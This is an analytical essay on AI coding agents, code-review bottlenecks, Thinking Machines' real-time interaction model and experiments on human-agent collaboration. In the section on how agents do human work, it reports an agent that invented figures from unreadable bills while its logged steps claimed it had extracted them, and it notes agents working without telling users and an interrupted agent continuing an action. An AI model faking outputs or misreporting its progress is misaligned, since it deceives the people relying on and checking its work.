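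An older comparison by the analytics vendor Faros AI (cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, 2026) found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, completed 21% more tasks and had 9% more bugs. Their pull requests were 154% larger, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. Teams that choose to use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so Chen and Stratton's design deserves more weight. Still, reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied probably coped better because the changes stayed readable.

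### Weak links in economics

Chen and Stratton build on a line of economic research about bottleneck tasks. An early model is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, which takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the quality of all its steps multiplied together:

value ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Ten steps at 99% quality give about 90% of the full value. If one of them drops to 50%, the total falls to about 46%, and producing more at the other nine doesn't repair the faulty step. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to automation, arguing in 2017 that growth may depend less on the tasks machines do well than on essential tasks that remain hard to improve. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but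 still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, tested the idea on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Projects rose by 50%. Releases rose by 30%, about a sixth of the percentage increase in commits. Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern with different developers and measures.

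The three economists also estimate how easily AI effort can replace human effort in making software. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights is

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When human and AI effort are both 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by only 21%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, would allow output to double. But the estimated elasticity reflects the tools and working methods of the period studied, and according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, better AI might ease the human bottlenecks late in the process.

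### More drafts and worse drafts

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how many drafts coders produce and how good those drafts are. Review can therefore slow down because more pull requests arrive or because more of them need repair. A firm that wants to speed up review has to know which matters more.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, argues that reviewers must have received worse drafts, since pull requests had not grown, and that adding reviewers would address the wrong problem. It quotes Chen and Stratton's remark that relief through better quality "would require improvements in the technology itself". But it also mentions evidence that reviewers may request more changes because their standards rose. A junior engineer told the economists that the firm began to require a senior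 engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages.

A rough calculation with the August figures suggests that volume matters at least as much. Let one reviewer spend a 40-hour week on reviews that take two hours each, which makes 20 readings a week, and let each draft that needs changes require one more reading. Developers used to submit 10 drafts a week and now submit 12.3. The share that needs changes has gone from 13% to 25%. For a single queue with random arrivals, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to the end of a reading:

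hours = 40 / (readings possible per week − readings needed per week)

| Situation | Readings needed | Readings possible | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 11.3 | 20 | 4.6 |
| With agents, no other change | 15.4 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 14% more review capacity | 15.4 | 22.8 | 5.4 |
| Drafts as good as before | 13.9 | 20 | 6.6 |
| As few drafts as before | 12.5 | 20 | 5.3 |
| AI returns half the faulty drafts before a person reads them | 13.8 | 20 | 6.5 |

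A small increase in capacity removes most of the delay, because queues grow steeply when reviewers are almost fully occupied. For the same reason, draft quality would matter much more if worse drafts also took longer to read. If each reading took 10% longer, the average in the second row would rise from 8.6 hours to more than 14. The published averages don't separate the two causes well enough to choose a remedy for a particular firm, but the firm could examine its own rejected drafts.

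Firms have already tried adding reviewers. In the August version, the share of workers who review code rose by 14%, but review still slowed down. Drafts can improve without better models. A developer can read the agent's code before submitting it, and a clearer specification can prevent some of the mistakes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Reviewers there complained that authors took too little responsibility for AI-assisted code. The strategies that developers found most useful included moving the burden back towards the author, giving review more resources and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most.

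In Murphy-Hill's survey, using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, because the teams with the worst queues may be the most likely to use it. Jellyfish, by contrast, says from its own experience that 18 engineers more than doubled the number of pull requests they got through when it switched on an AI reviewer for them. Jellyfish admits that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity, and engineers can raise the number by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

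The data from Chen and Stratton's firms can't settle this either, because the firms had barely used AI review. About 80% had an AI review tool by March 2026, but the tools were used on only 10.8% of pull requests. If the shares of comments and pull requests cover the same work, the tools left about twice as many comments on each pull request they reviewed as an average pull request receives in total. An AI reviewer saves the human reviewer a reading if it sends faulty drafts back before they reach her, as in the last row of the table, but it gives her more to read if it adds comments to drafts already awaiting her review.

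Sometimes it is best to leave the bottleneck alone. Agents make it easy to write code that nobody badly needs, and if most of the extra drafts in the queue are of this kind, the firm loses little by letting them wait. Woodruff goes further and regards the delay as an effective safety measure, since people catch bad changes before customers see them. That fairly describes the changes that reviewers send back, but not a sound change that sits untouched for four days. The time spent waiting for a reviewer grew just as much as the time spent in review.

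### Reviewers who already know the code

In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. So for most changes, only the few engineers who have worked on that part of the system could review them, no matter how many engineers the firm employs.

This makes it hard to add review capacity by hiring. A new engineer can start writing code with an agent in the first week, but needs much longer to learn why the refund module treats discounts oddly. The people who could teach her are the reviewers who already have a queue. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at them about once a week. In Reviewsaur's typical repository, one person gives 40% of the approvals. A firm that relies on so few reviewers could double its engineering staff and get no more reviews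 for the first few months.

The 82.8% doesn't prove that familiarity is necessary. Engineers often choose a teammate to review their code out of habit, and the software that suggests reviewers tends to propose people who have worked on the code before. Meta (2022) described retraining such a model so that its top three suggestions included the actual reviewer nearly 75% of the time. A system like this reinforces whatever pattern it learned from. It would be worth testing whether familiarity matters by randomly assigning some changes to capable engineers who don't know the code, having an agent explain it to them, and comparing the defects they catch with those caught by familiar reviewers. If they did nearly as well, the firm could use far more of its engineers as reviewers than it thinks.

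If the reviewers who know the code instead stop reading changes, the firm first loses what they know but never wrote down, such as when the accountants close their books. Fewer people then have such knowledge, because engineers used to learn a system by writing it, and where agents write the code, reading changes is one of the main ways left to keep up. If a fifth of those who know a module leave each year and nobody replaces them, about half remain after three years. The code also changes, so even those who stay know it less well.

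This loss would not appear in the firm's figures at first, because approvals would be faster and most changes would be fine. The firm would notice it during an outage that the agents misdiagnose, or when it wants to bring back human review and finds that nobody is qualified to do it. Teams that gave up review from the start accept this risk knowingly and put a great deal of work into specifications and tests to compensate, while a firm that gradually loses its reviewers takes on the same risk without those tests.

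### Agents that check their own work

Many firms already let agents do part of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Among respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

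The sponsor sells a reviewer that is separate from the coding agent, so it profits if readers conclude that review is overloaded and that an agent shouldn't check its own code. The second conclusion is sensible anyway, because an agent may well repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own code.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do, though not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change could affect the rest of the system. In many of these reviews, therefore, people approve code without understanding much of it. More time alone won't fix that if reviewers lack context, but a clear account of which parts of the system the change affects might.

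CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends choosing which changes to escalate by how much damage a mistake could do. Changes to payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer responsible for that area, whether a person or an AI wrote them. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go live without human review, and engineers who ship risky changes without requesting review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. Few organisations are ready to copy this, since 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

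### Two futures for review

Chen and Stratton use their model to project software output to 2031. If review keeps its present pace, output rises by 57.8%, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. By 2031, the firm with faster review produces 2.8 times as much as the firm whose review pace hasn't changed.

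The size of the gap is an argument for automating review. To produce 4.4 times as much with the same reviewers, a firm has to cut human review time per finished piece of work to about 23% of today's level. Reviewers won't read four times as fast, and hiring is slow for the reasons above. AI reviewers improve as the models that write the code improve, and the firms in the study have hardly begun to use them.

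But the projection depends on how fast review gets, regardless of who does it. A firm could reach the same 23% by halving the time a person needs to review each change and sending people only 45% of the changes. Smaller pull requests, a summary of what could break and tests that the reviewer trusts would make each review faster. Sending people fewer changes would require a reliable way to pick out the dangerous ones. The people who know the code would then keep reading the parts where their knowledge matters most.

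For now the evidence favours this second course. Bug reports stayed level at firms where people still did most of the reviewing, and nobody knows whether they would have done so without those people. That may change in a few years, especially if AI reviewers do well in tests on planted defects and past incidents. The 341% is probably too high in either case, because a firm that no longer waits for review will soon wait for something else, such as a decision about what to build.

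The figure will nevertheless pressure managers to speed up review, and Woodruff worries that many will do it by loosening the rules for approval. On a dashboard, that looks the same as helping reviewers understand changes more quickly, because time to approval falls either way. A firm could tell the two apart by counting defects that reach customers, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations do so.

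## Thinking Machines' proposal for real-time interaction

Firms can also shorten reviews by improving what people see of an agent's work and how they respond to it. Most attempts change the software around a model, but Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company Mira Murati founded, wants to change the model itself. In May 2026 it previewed TML-Interaction-Small, a model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time, and argued that people need such a model in order to stay involved in work with AI.

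### Why people drop out

Thinking Machines assumes that in most real work, people can't state all their requirements at the start and leave the AI to finish alone. The refund feature is an example. Karpathy's overnight loop and the matching of old games are exceptions, because a score or the original program defines success in advance.

The next premise is that a chatbot works in turns. While the user types or speaks, it perceives nothing of what she is doing. While it generates an answer, it takes in nothing new until it finishes or she interrupts it. The lab compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person. It concludes that little of what people know, want and judge can reach the model, and that this pushes them out of work where they are still needed.

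The lab quotes a leading model's documentation, in which the developer reports that the benefits were "less clear" when people used the model interactively, partly because some users thought it too slow. Long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability. The lab takes this as evidence that developers have neglected interaction, but the passage could also support removing people, since users got more from the model when they left it alone. To decide between the two readings, one would have to make interaction faster and see whether autonomous runs still do better.

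The conclusion is also too general, because a narrow channel is only one reason people lose their part in the work. StrongDM's engineers stopped reading code by choice, and the reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms stayed in the process but had too much to read. A narrow channel does seem to have been the problem for the developer in METR's first trial who couldn't convey to the model why an odd-looking line had to stay.

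### Duets, planners and a delivery round

The lab takes its account of good communication from a psychology paper, Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), which uses the example of two people playing a piano duet. The players have to agree on the piece and then keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness. To do this they need common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. Clark and Brennan stress that the players must update this common ground "moment by moment". Grounding is the process of checking that the other person has understood.

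Thinking Machines lists three conditions that make this easier: both people can see and handle the same things, each receives information as the other produces it, and both can send and receive at once. Someone giving directions who sees a frown at "left at the mill" can rephrase before finishing the sentence. Clark and Krych (2004) therefore treat speaking as a joint process, citing earlier research in which the listener helps determine how long a speaker's turn lasts. Brennan writes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people check understanding in larger chunks when they use email and letters. A prompt to an agent can be a very large chunk, because the next check may come after an hour of work.

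According to the same theory, writing has two advantages that the lab doesn't list. A reader can reread a text, and a writer can revise it before sending it. A lawyer comparing two versions of a contract clause needs these abilities more than a fast reply.

The lab's other sources concern knowledge that people can't write down beforehand. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which is about economic planning, argues that almost everyone has some "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and that it is useful only if they make the decisions that depend on it, or at least help to make them. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge gained through experience. Scott thinks it suits complex tasks so uncertain that people have to feel their way.

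Suppose a dispatcher at a bakery asks an agent to plan the morning's deliveries and gives it the addresses, the vans and the shops' opening hours. As the routes appear on a map, she sees a van turning into Mill Lane at half past eight and says, "Not there, that's when the school opens." She hadn't mentioned this in her instructions because no earlier plan had sent a van there at that hour, so she had never had a reason to think about it. If the agent hears her at once, it only has to move one stop, but by the time the plan is finished, it will have fitted eleven other stops around the mistake.

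The longer the agent takes, the more time she loses by correcting it late. If it needs two minutes for the whole plan, she types a sentence and has a new plan two minutes later. If it needs six hours, she may lose most of a day, but she might have had to watch for hours to catch the mistake live. Live correction is therefore most useful on tasks that are too long to repeat casually but short enough to watch.

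Hayek's argument doesn't fully support the lab's proposal either. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, which is different from improving the planner's communication with them. At the bakery, leaving decisions to the people on the spot could mean that the dispatcher plans the routes herself, using software that calculates driving times.

### A fast model in front of a slow one

Most voice assistants use a small separate program to detect silence. After a long enough silence, the program treats the user's turn as finished, and the large model begins to answer. The program easily misclassifies a pause to think as the end of a turn.

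TML-Interaction-Small does not use this program. It alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, much of it silence, all in one continuous sequence. Because pauses and overlapping speech are part of the sequence, the model can learn when to wait and when to speak over someone. A user can ask it to translate while she talks or to tell her when she has written a bug. If she asks an ordinary voice assistant to count her push-ups, it may agree but then stay silent, because it responds only after hearing a voice.

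The short slices limit the model's size, and the lab's larger models are still too slow. The model has 276 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but uses only 12 billion at a time. Goedecke observes in *Thinking Machines and interaction models* that a model this fast can't be particularly intelligent. So when a task needs a search, a tool or long reasoning, the fast model passes the whole conversation to a slower background model. Meanwhile, it keeps talking to the user, and it brings up the results at a suitable moment.

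The proposal is meant to remedy delegation, but it therefore still relies on it. On a task that takes an hour, the user talks to the fast model while the slow one does the work out of sight. She can have a pleasant conversation the whole time and still learn too late that the slow model misunderstood her. Whether she is better off than with a chat window depends on whether her remarks change the work in progress and whether the fast model tells her enough about that work to prompt the right remarks.

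The two models share their context, but the lab says it has "just scratched the surface" of how they can work together. In the same month, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) announced $100,000 grants and listed among the open questions how people can get live updates from an agent during a long task and steer it. Until someone answers that question, the system is much better suited to a ten-minute conversation than to the long agent runs that started the dispute.

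Even stopping a task can be difficult. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that when a user interrupts, the agent may stop speaking but continue an action already under way. Someone who says "wait, wrong customer" could silence the assistant without stopping the refund.

### What the benchmarks measure

Thinking Machines tested its system against live voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. FD-bench (Full-Duplex-Bench) is a set of tests for systems that can listen and speak at the same time.

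| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival in the lab's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay before the reply starts | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 seconds (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Handling of overlapping speech | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| FD-bench v3 | Correct tool use from hesitant speech | 68.0%, with background model | 58.0% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |
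| BigBench Audio | Reasoning about spoken questions | 75.7%, or 96.5% with background model | 96.6% (GPT-realtime-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Following instructions in a long spoken conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |
| QIVD | Answering questions about a video | 54.0% | 59.0% (Qwen 3.5 Omni) |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | 89.7% | 95.2% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |

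The lab's system is clearly ahead of its rivals on timing but behind on several tests of intelligence. Some of the rivals' best scores come from settings that let the model think before it answers. Among models that reply at once, the lab's system leads on Audio MultiChallenge and on written instructions, but not on video questions.

A delay of 0.40 seconds is 0.17 seconds shorter than Gemini's. Over 200 exchanges a day, that saves only 34 seconds, so any benefit has to come from better conversation. Smaller models that handle only speech can be faster. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a delay of 0.17 seconds for one of them, PersonaPlex.

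The score of 77.8 is more informative. The test plays recorded speech to the model in four situations: the user interrupts, murmurs something like "uh-huh", talks to someone else, or speaks while other voices are in the background. The model should stop talking in the first case and usually keep talking in the others. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) found a trade-off across five systems. Those that stopped quickly also stopped for speech that wasn't meant for them, while those that kept talking were slow to respond to real corrections. A lead of more than 23 points suggests that the lab has reduced this trade-off considerably.

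However, a recording can't react to what the model does. Grounding requires both sides to adjust to each other, so a test with recorded speech can't show whether a user and the model come to understand each other better.

The lead on tool use is less certain. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) reports a score of 60% for GPT-Realtime, higher than any OpenAI model scored in the lab's comparison. With only 100 scenarios, a gap of eight or ten points could be partly luck. Goedecke also suspects that adding a strong background model was an easy way to get impressive scores, but concedes that a model built for live conversation must be able to hand over hard tasks.

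The lab also built or adapted tests for skills that older benchmarks don't cover, such as speaking at a set time or counting repetitions in a video. It says no existing model could meaningfully perform these tasks. Other models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. This is good evidence that the model can do something new, though the lab chose the tasks.

None of these tests measures whether a person and the model produce better work together. Thinking Machines hasn't reported a trial that compares work produced through live interaction with work produced through a chat window, so its central claim remains untested. Other researchers have measured the joint output of people and agents, but with different interfaces.

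The gap is common in this field. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 works evaluating voice agents check which actions the agent carried out or what changed as a result. In one published report they examined, the system scored 82.5% on choosing the right tool but got the complete instruction to that tool exactly right only 33.0% of the time. An assistant can sound natural and pick the refund function, yet still refund the wrong amount.

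### Quiet offices and thirty agents

Speech and video may suit only a few kinds of office work. The lab's demonstrations include counting the animals in a story and correcting someone's posture, and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) suggests coaching athletes and monitoring surgery. An accountant in a shared office may not want to talk to her computer about a client's debts. Most people speak faster than they type, so voice lets them give the model information more quickly. But they read faster than they listen, so spoken replies can take longer to absorb than written ones.

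Defenders can reply that the model also handles text and the video could show a screen instead of a face. An analyst could ask the model to warn them whenever a formula refers to the wrong column, and then work in silence. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, 2004) describes how colleagues in different places can look at the same document on linked screens, which gives them some of the benefits of sitting together. For much office work, sharing the document is probably more useful than talking.

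Limited attention is a harder problem to solve. A person who follows thirty agents can give each one two minutes an hour. A better interface lets her learn more in those two minutes, but she still misses what happens in the other 58. In *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, Haldar describes getting through ten times as much work in a day with agents, then struggling to reconstruct what had been accomplished. Haldar blames the interface and built a tool that shows all the agents' sessions in one view, but still wants a short written account of what they achieved. This is one user's experience, without measurements, but it suggests that people need help with finished work as well as work in progress.

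The lab would respond to the problem of attention by saying that the user doesn't need to watch the thirty agents, because the fast model could follow them and alert her when one needs her. This form of escalation would work well when an agent can detect its own uncertainty, for example because two addresses conflict. It would not work for Mill Lane, because a model that has no information about the school has no reason to ask about it. To recognize when to consult the dispatcher, the model would need the same knowledge that makes her worth consulting.

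She could instead run fewer agents and give each more attention. With three, she has 20 minutes an hour for each. If all three produce usable results, thirty unattended agents produce as many if one in ten of their results is usable, not counting the time she spends finding the good ones. Which is better depends on the work. She can easily sort thirty attempts at speeding up a program by running them, but someone has to read each of thirty contract drafts carefully.

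### Better software around existing models

Perhaps people can get most of the benefit without a new kind of model. Before the lab's announcement, a developer had connected OpenAI's live voice model to the coding agent Claude Code. Zhang's *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model* describes how this home-made system handled the lab's demonstrations. It did very well at fetching a company's latest earnings and drawing a chart while talking. In the animal-counting task, it counted the deer correctly but miscounted the next three. In a timed quiz, the background agent detected that time was up, but the voice kept playing audio it had already generated.

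Zhang concludes that a new model and better software are two ways to reach the same goal. The lab disagrees, arguing that general models will outperform hand-built components as they improve. Zhang's results support the lab on tasks where fractions of a second matter. But few changes to a refund module or a delivery plan depend on fractions of a second, so the software may be good enough for these. Zhang also found that the coding tool Open Code adjusts when the user redirects it mid-task, while Claude Code tends to ignore the user. Both tools work in turns, so developers can apparently let users correct a tool mid-task without retraining a model to listen continuously.

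Some designers want less conversation with AI. Pike describes interfaces that put the document in the middle of the screen and the chat to one side. Buckenham objects that users of AI tools have to describe changes instead of making them directly. The dispatcher could drag the stop off Mill Lane faster than she could explain the problem, and the agent could rearrange the rest.

This approach has at least some measured support. In *CHORUS* (2026), a study of software that lets professional translators work with several AI agents, participants took 33.8% less time than with the comparison system (confidence interval about 23% to 43%) and reported less effort. Completion time alone doesn't show whether the translations were as good, but it is more relevant to the disputed claim than a delay of 0.40 seconds.

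### Releases since May

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the lab's next large release in July, a general model with weights that anyone can download. The lab had promised a wider release of the interaction model later in the year, but in November its website still pointed to the May preview.

Other groups soon described similar systems. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) presents a model with about 8 billion parameters based on the same idea, which its developers say they reached independently. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that began speaking too early in 8.0% of turns, compared with 13.5% for GPT-Realtime. Good turn-taking apparently doesn't require a very large model, which should make the live part of such systems cheap to run. *DIVE* (2026) also lists SeedRealtime, a commercial system that continuously takes in sound,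 video and text.

The largest launch was OpenAI's voice model, which *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced in July. It has the same division of labour, with a live model that talks while a stronger one works in the background. It didn't support video or screen sharing at launch, so it couldn't yet share the user's view of the work. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that OpenAI kept the two parts separate so that a slow tool can't delay the conversation.

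In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported a gain of 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench over its previous live model. Thinking Machines' lead over GPT-realtime-2.0 on version 1.5 of the benchmark was about as large, though the two results may not be directly comparable. The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, or $24 for an eight-hour day, before the cost of the background model. That price is unlikely to be the obstacle for a company whose researchers use hundreds of dollars of computing a day.

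User studies so far have mainly evaluated the conversation itself. In OpenAI's tests, people who had matched five-to-ten-minute conversations strongly preferred GPT-Live to the company's older voice mode. The language-learning company Speak found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems. Fewer interruptions matter to someone searching for a word in Spanish, but neither result shows how much the learners learned or whether anyone finished a piece of work sooner.

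OpenAI also expects voice to help people manage long-running agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). OpenAI brought the feature to desktop computers two weeks after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reports that a user can start several tasks in one conversation and leave agents to complete them. In the company's example, ChatGPT checks a calendar, searches an inbox for flight changes and prepares meeting notes "while you make coffee or work on something else".

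## Experiments that change how people and agents share a task

Thinking Machines has not compared live interaction with an ordinary chat window, but other researchers have run similar small experiments with text interfaces. The most useful ones keep the task and model the same and change only how the person and the agent work together.

### With and without turns

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace where a person and an agent edited the same document. Either could send a message at any time, and the agent received a notice whenever the person changed something. In a second version, the person and the agent had to take turns, and the person's controls were disabled while the agent worked. Both versions used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

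Twenty travel planners and twenty data analysts tried both versions. The travel plans scored 0.84 out of 1 without turns and 0.81 with them, and the data analyses scored 0.81 and 0.79. Satisfaction rose more, from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 among the planners and to 4.25 among the analysts. In each group, 14 of the 20 people (70%) preferred the version without turns. If people chose at random, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time in a group of 20.

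The freer interface therefore pleased people more than it improved their work. A GPT-4o agent works in short bursts, so the experiment doesn't show how much time interruptions would save on a run of several hours.

Having a person involved at all seems to have mattered more. In the main experiment, 99 people completed 150 sessions with the agent, then compared each joint result with one an agent had produced alone from the original request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. They had helped to make the joint results, which probably made them rate those results more highly. This hardly matters for travel plans, because a plan's quality depends on the traveller's preferences, but an independent judge would have been better for the data analyses.

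Involving a person can also leave more tasks unfinished. Shao and colleagues tested agents with a simulated user in place of real people and limited each run to 30 steps. GPT-4o alone finished 87.3% of the travel plans, and the finished plans scored 0.591 on average. With the simulated user and an extra planning stage, it finished only 73.5%, with an average score of 0.667. If unfinished plans count as zero, the averages are 0.52 alone and 0.49 with the user, so GPT-4o no longer does better with the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still does, scoring 0.57 alone and 0.64 with the user. Real people made sure that every task got finished, although 65% of their sessions had communication failures, such as an agent continuing to work without telling the user what it was doing.

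### When the agent calls on the person

In most systems, the person plans the work and calls on the AI for parts of it. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed these roles in *Human Tool*. They started from a meta-analysis in which adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. They suspected that people in these cases were spending their effort on coordination, which the AI could do better.

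A day before the experiment, each participant filled in a questionnaire about their skills, knowledge and preferences, and about which decisions needed their approval. The agent received these answers as a profile. It broke the task into parts and decided whether to do each part alone or ask the person. It was supposed to ask when it needed judgment or creativity, a fact that only the person had, or permission.

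Of the 32 participants, 16 planned trips and 16 wrote story outlines. Each did two tasks of the same kind, one with the agent in charge and one in an ordinary chat that the participant led. Both versions used GPT-4o and the same travel or writing tools, and each task lasted 15 minutes. Half the participants started with the agent-led version and half with the chat.

| Measure | Person leads | Agent leads |
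|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans, checked by a script | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Quality of story outlines, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by 20 people | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort in story writing (lower is easier) | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but not by a statistically significant amount. One participant said the agent "did the dirty work".

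These are large gains for the same people and the same model, and they are evidence against the idea that human judgment was the limit. But the gains may not have come from putting the agent in charge, because the new version also asked much better questions, guided people step by step and encouraged them. An ordinary chat that asked good questions but left the plan to the person might have done as well, and Tang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test the agent alone, so the experiment can't show what the person added.

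People in Human Tool are in the loop by the definition used here, since the agent waits for their answers. But Weiss distinguishes the "centaur", where a person directs the AI, from the "reverse centaur", where the AI directs the person, and Human Tool is clearly the second. Tang and colleagues reply that the system still serves human goals, and that people matter more when their few contributions are decisive.

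That reply is convincing for someone planning their own holiday, but weaker for an employee who answers an agent's questions all day for someone else's benefit. The employee may see each question without the plan behind it, and so can't object to a part the agent didn't ask about, such as the van's route past the school in Mill Lane. Some participants already felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints. Being able to see the whole plan and change it without being asked probably matters most.

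### Whole tasks and single steps

People and agents can also share a task by doing different steps of it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) first compared how people and agents do the same job. The researchers hired three professionals for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing attendance data or designing a company's web page, and recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks.

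On tasks that both the professionals and the agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The professionals charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate used $0.94 and $2.39 of computing. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye. Two of the three people who made a web page adapted it to phones and tablets without being told to, but no agent did.

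Some of the failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and delivered them in a neat spreadsheet. Its recorded steps still described extracting data from the bills. A better view of the agent's progress won't help people step in early if the progress report is false. An interface that put each figure next to the bill it supposedly came from would be more useful.

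The price difference also shrinks once someone has to check the work. Suppose the $2.39 agent succeeds half the time and a professional redoes the failures. Delegation then saves money only if checking costs less than

0.5 × $24.79 − $2.39 ≈ $10

per task. A quick look at the spreadsheet costs less than that, but it would not expose the invented figures. Comparing every figure with its bill could cost nearly as much as typing them in.

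The professionals were free to use AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, and those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. The groups are too small for this to be strong support for collaboration. Only about a quarter of the 48 professionals used AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the faster group had roughly nine people and the slower one three. The professionals also chose their own method, and Wang and colleagues note that the less expert workers were more likely to hand over everything.

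The researchers deliberately divided the steps of a data analysis between a person and the agent Manus, which had failed the task because it couldn't navigate the folders. The person collected the files, and Manus then did the analysis correctly. This was 68.7% faster than the person working alone, but it is a single illustrated case. Showing Manus a record of how people had done the task didn't help, apparently because it already had the method and only lacked the ability to navigate the folders. A similar record did help an agent with the scanned bills. It is therefore worth finding out whether an agent lacks an ability or an instruction before redesigning the division of labour.

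### Professionals on their own work

Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, attorneys and sound designers, doing their real work. Each brought problems that needed expertise, at least five steps and about an hour. They worked with Claude, mostly the Sonnet 5.5 model, in two sessions each. The researchers encouraged them to use the agent at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second.

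In Kolab, annotators followed 692 agent outputs through the recordings and found that the professionals used 65.9% as they were, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Much of this happened outside the chat, where the agent couldn't see it. An architect, for instance, liked the zoning in a floor plan but rebuilt the walls in design software to fix the lobby. Kolab has no condition in which the agent works alone, so it can't show whether the professionals improved the results.

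A session had about seven such outputs. If rejections fell at random, about a third of sessions would have none (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32), and about one in twenty would have no changes or rejections. Rejections probably cluster in bad sessions, so the true shares are likely higher. Still, an agent that built each step on the last without showing anyone would often have built on something the professional didn't want. The study didn't test whether the professional was right to object.

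People were mostly satisfied with the collaboration, rating 84.6% of the steps 4 or 5 out of 5. Satisfaction was slightly lower where the person and the agent worked at the same time (a correlation of −0.24), perhaps because keeping track of the agent's work as well as their own takes effort. In one session the agent was the bottleneck. A sound designer waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse a video and another 10 for ideas about a fragment of it, and by then had finished most of the other work. Claude became more useful once the designer gave it small jobs such as finding a particular sound effect.

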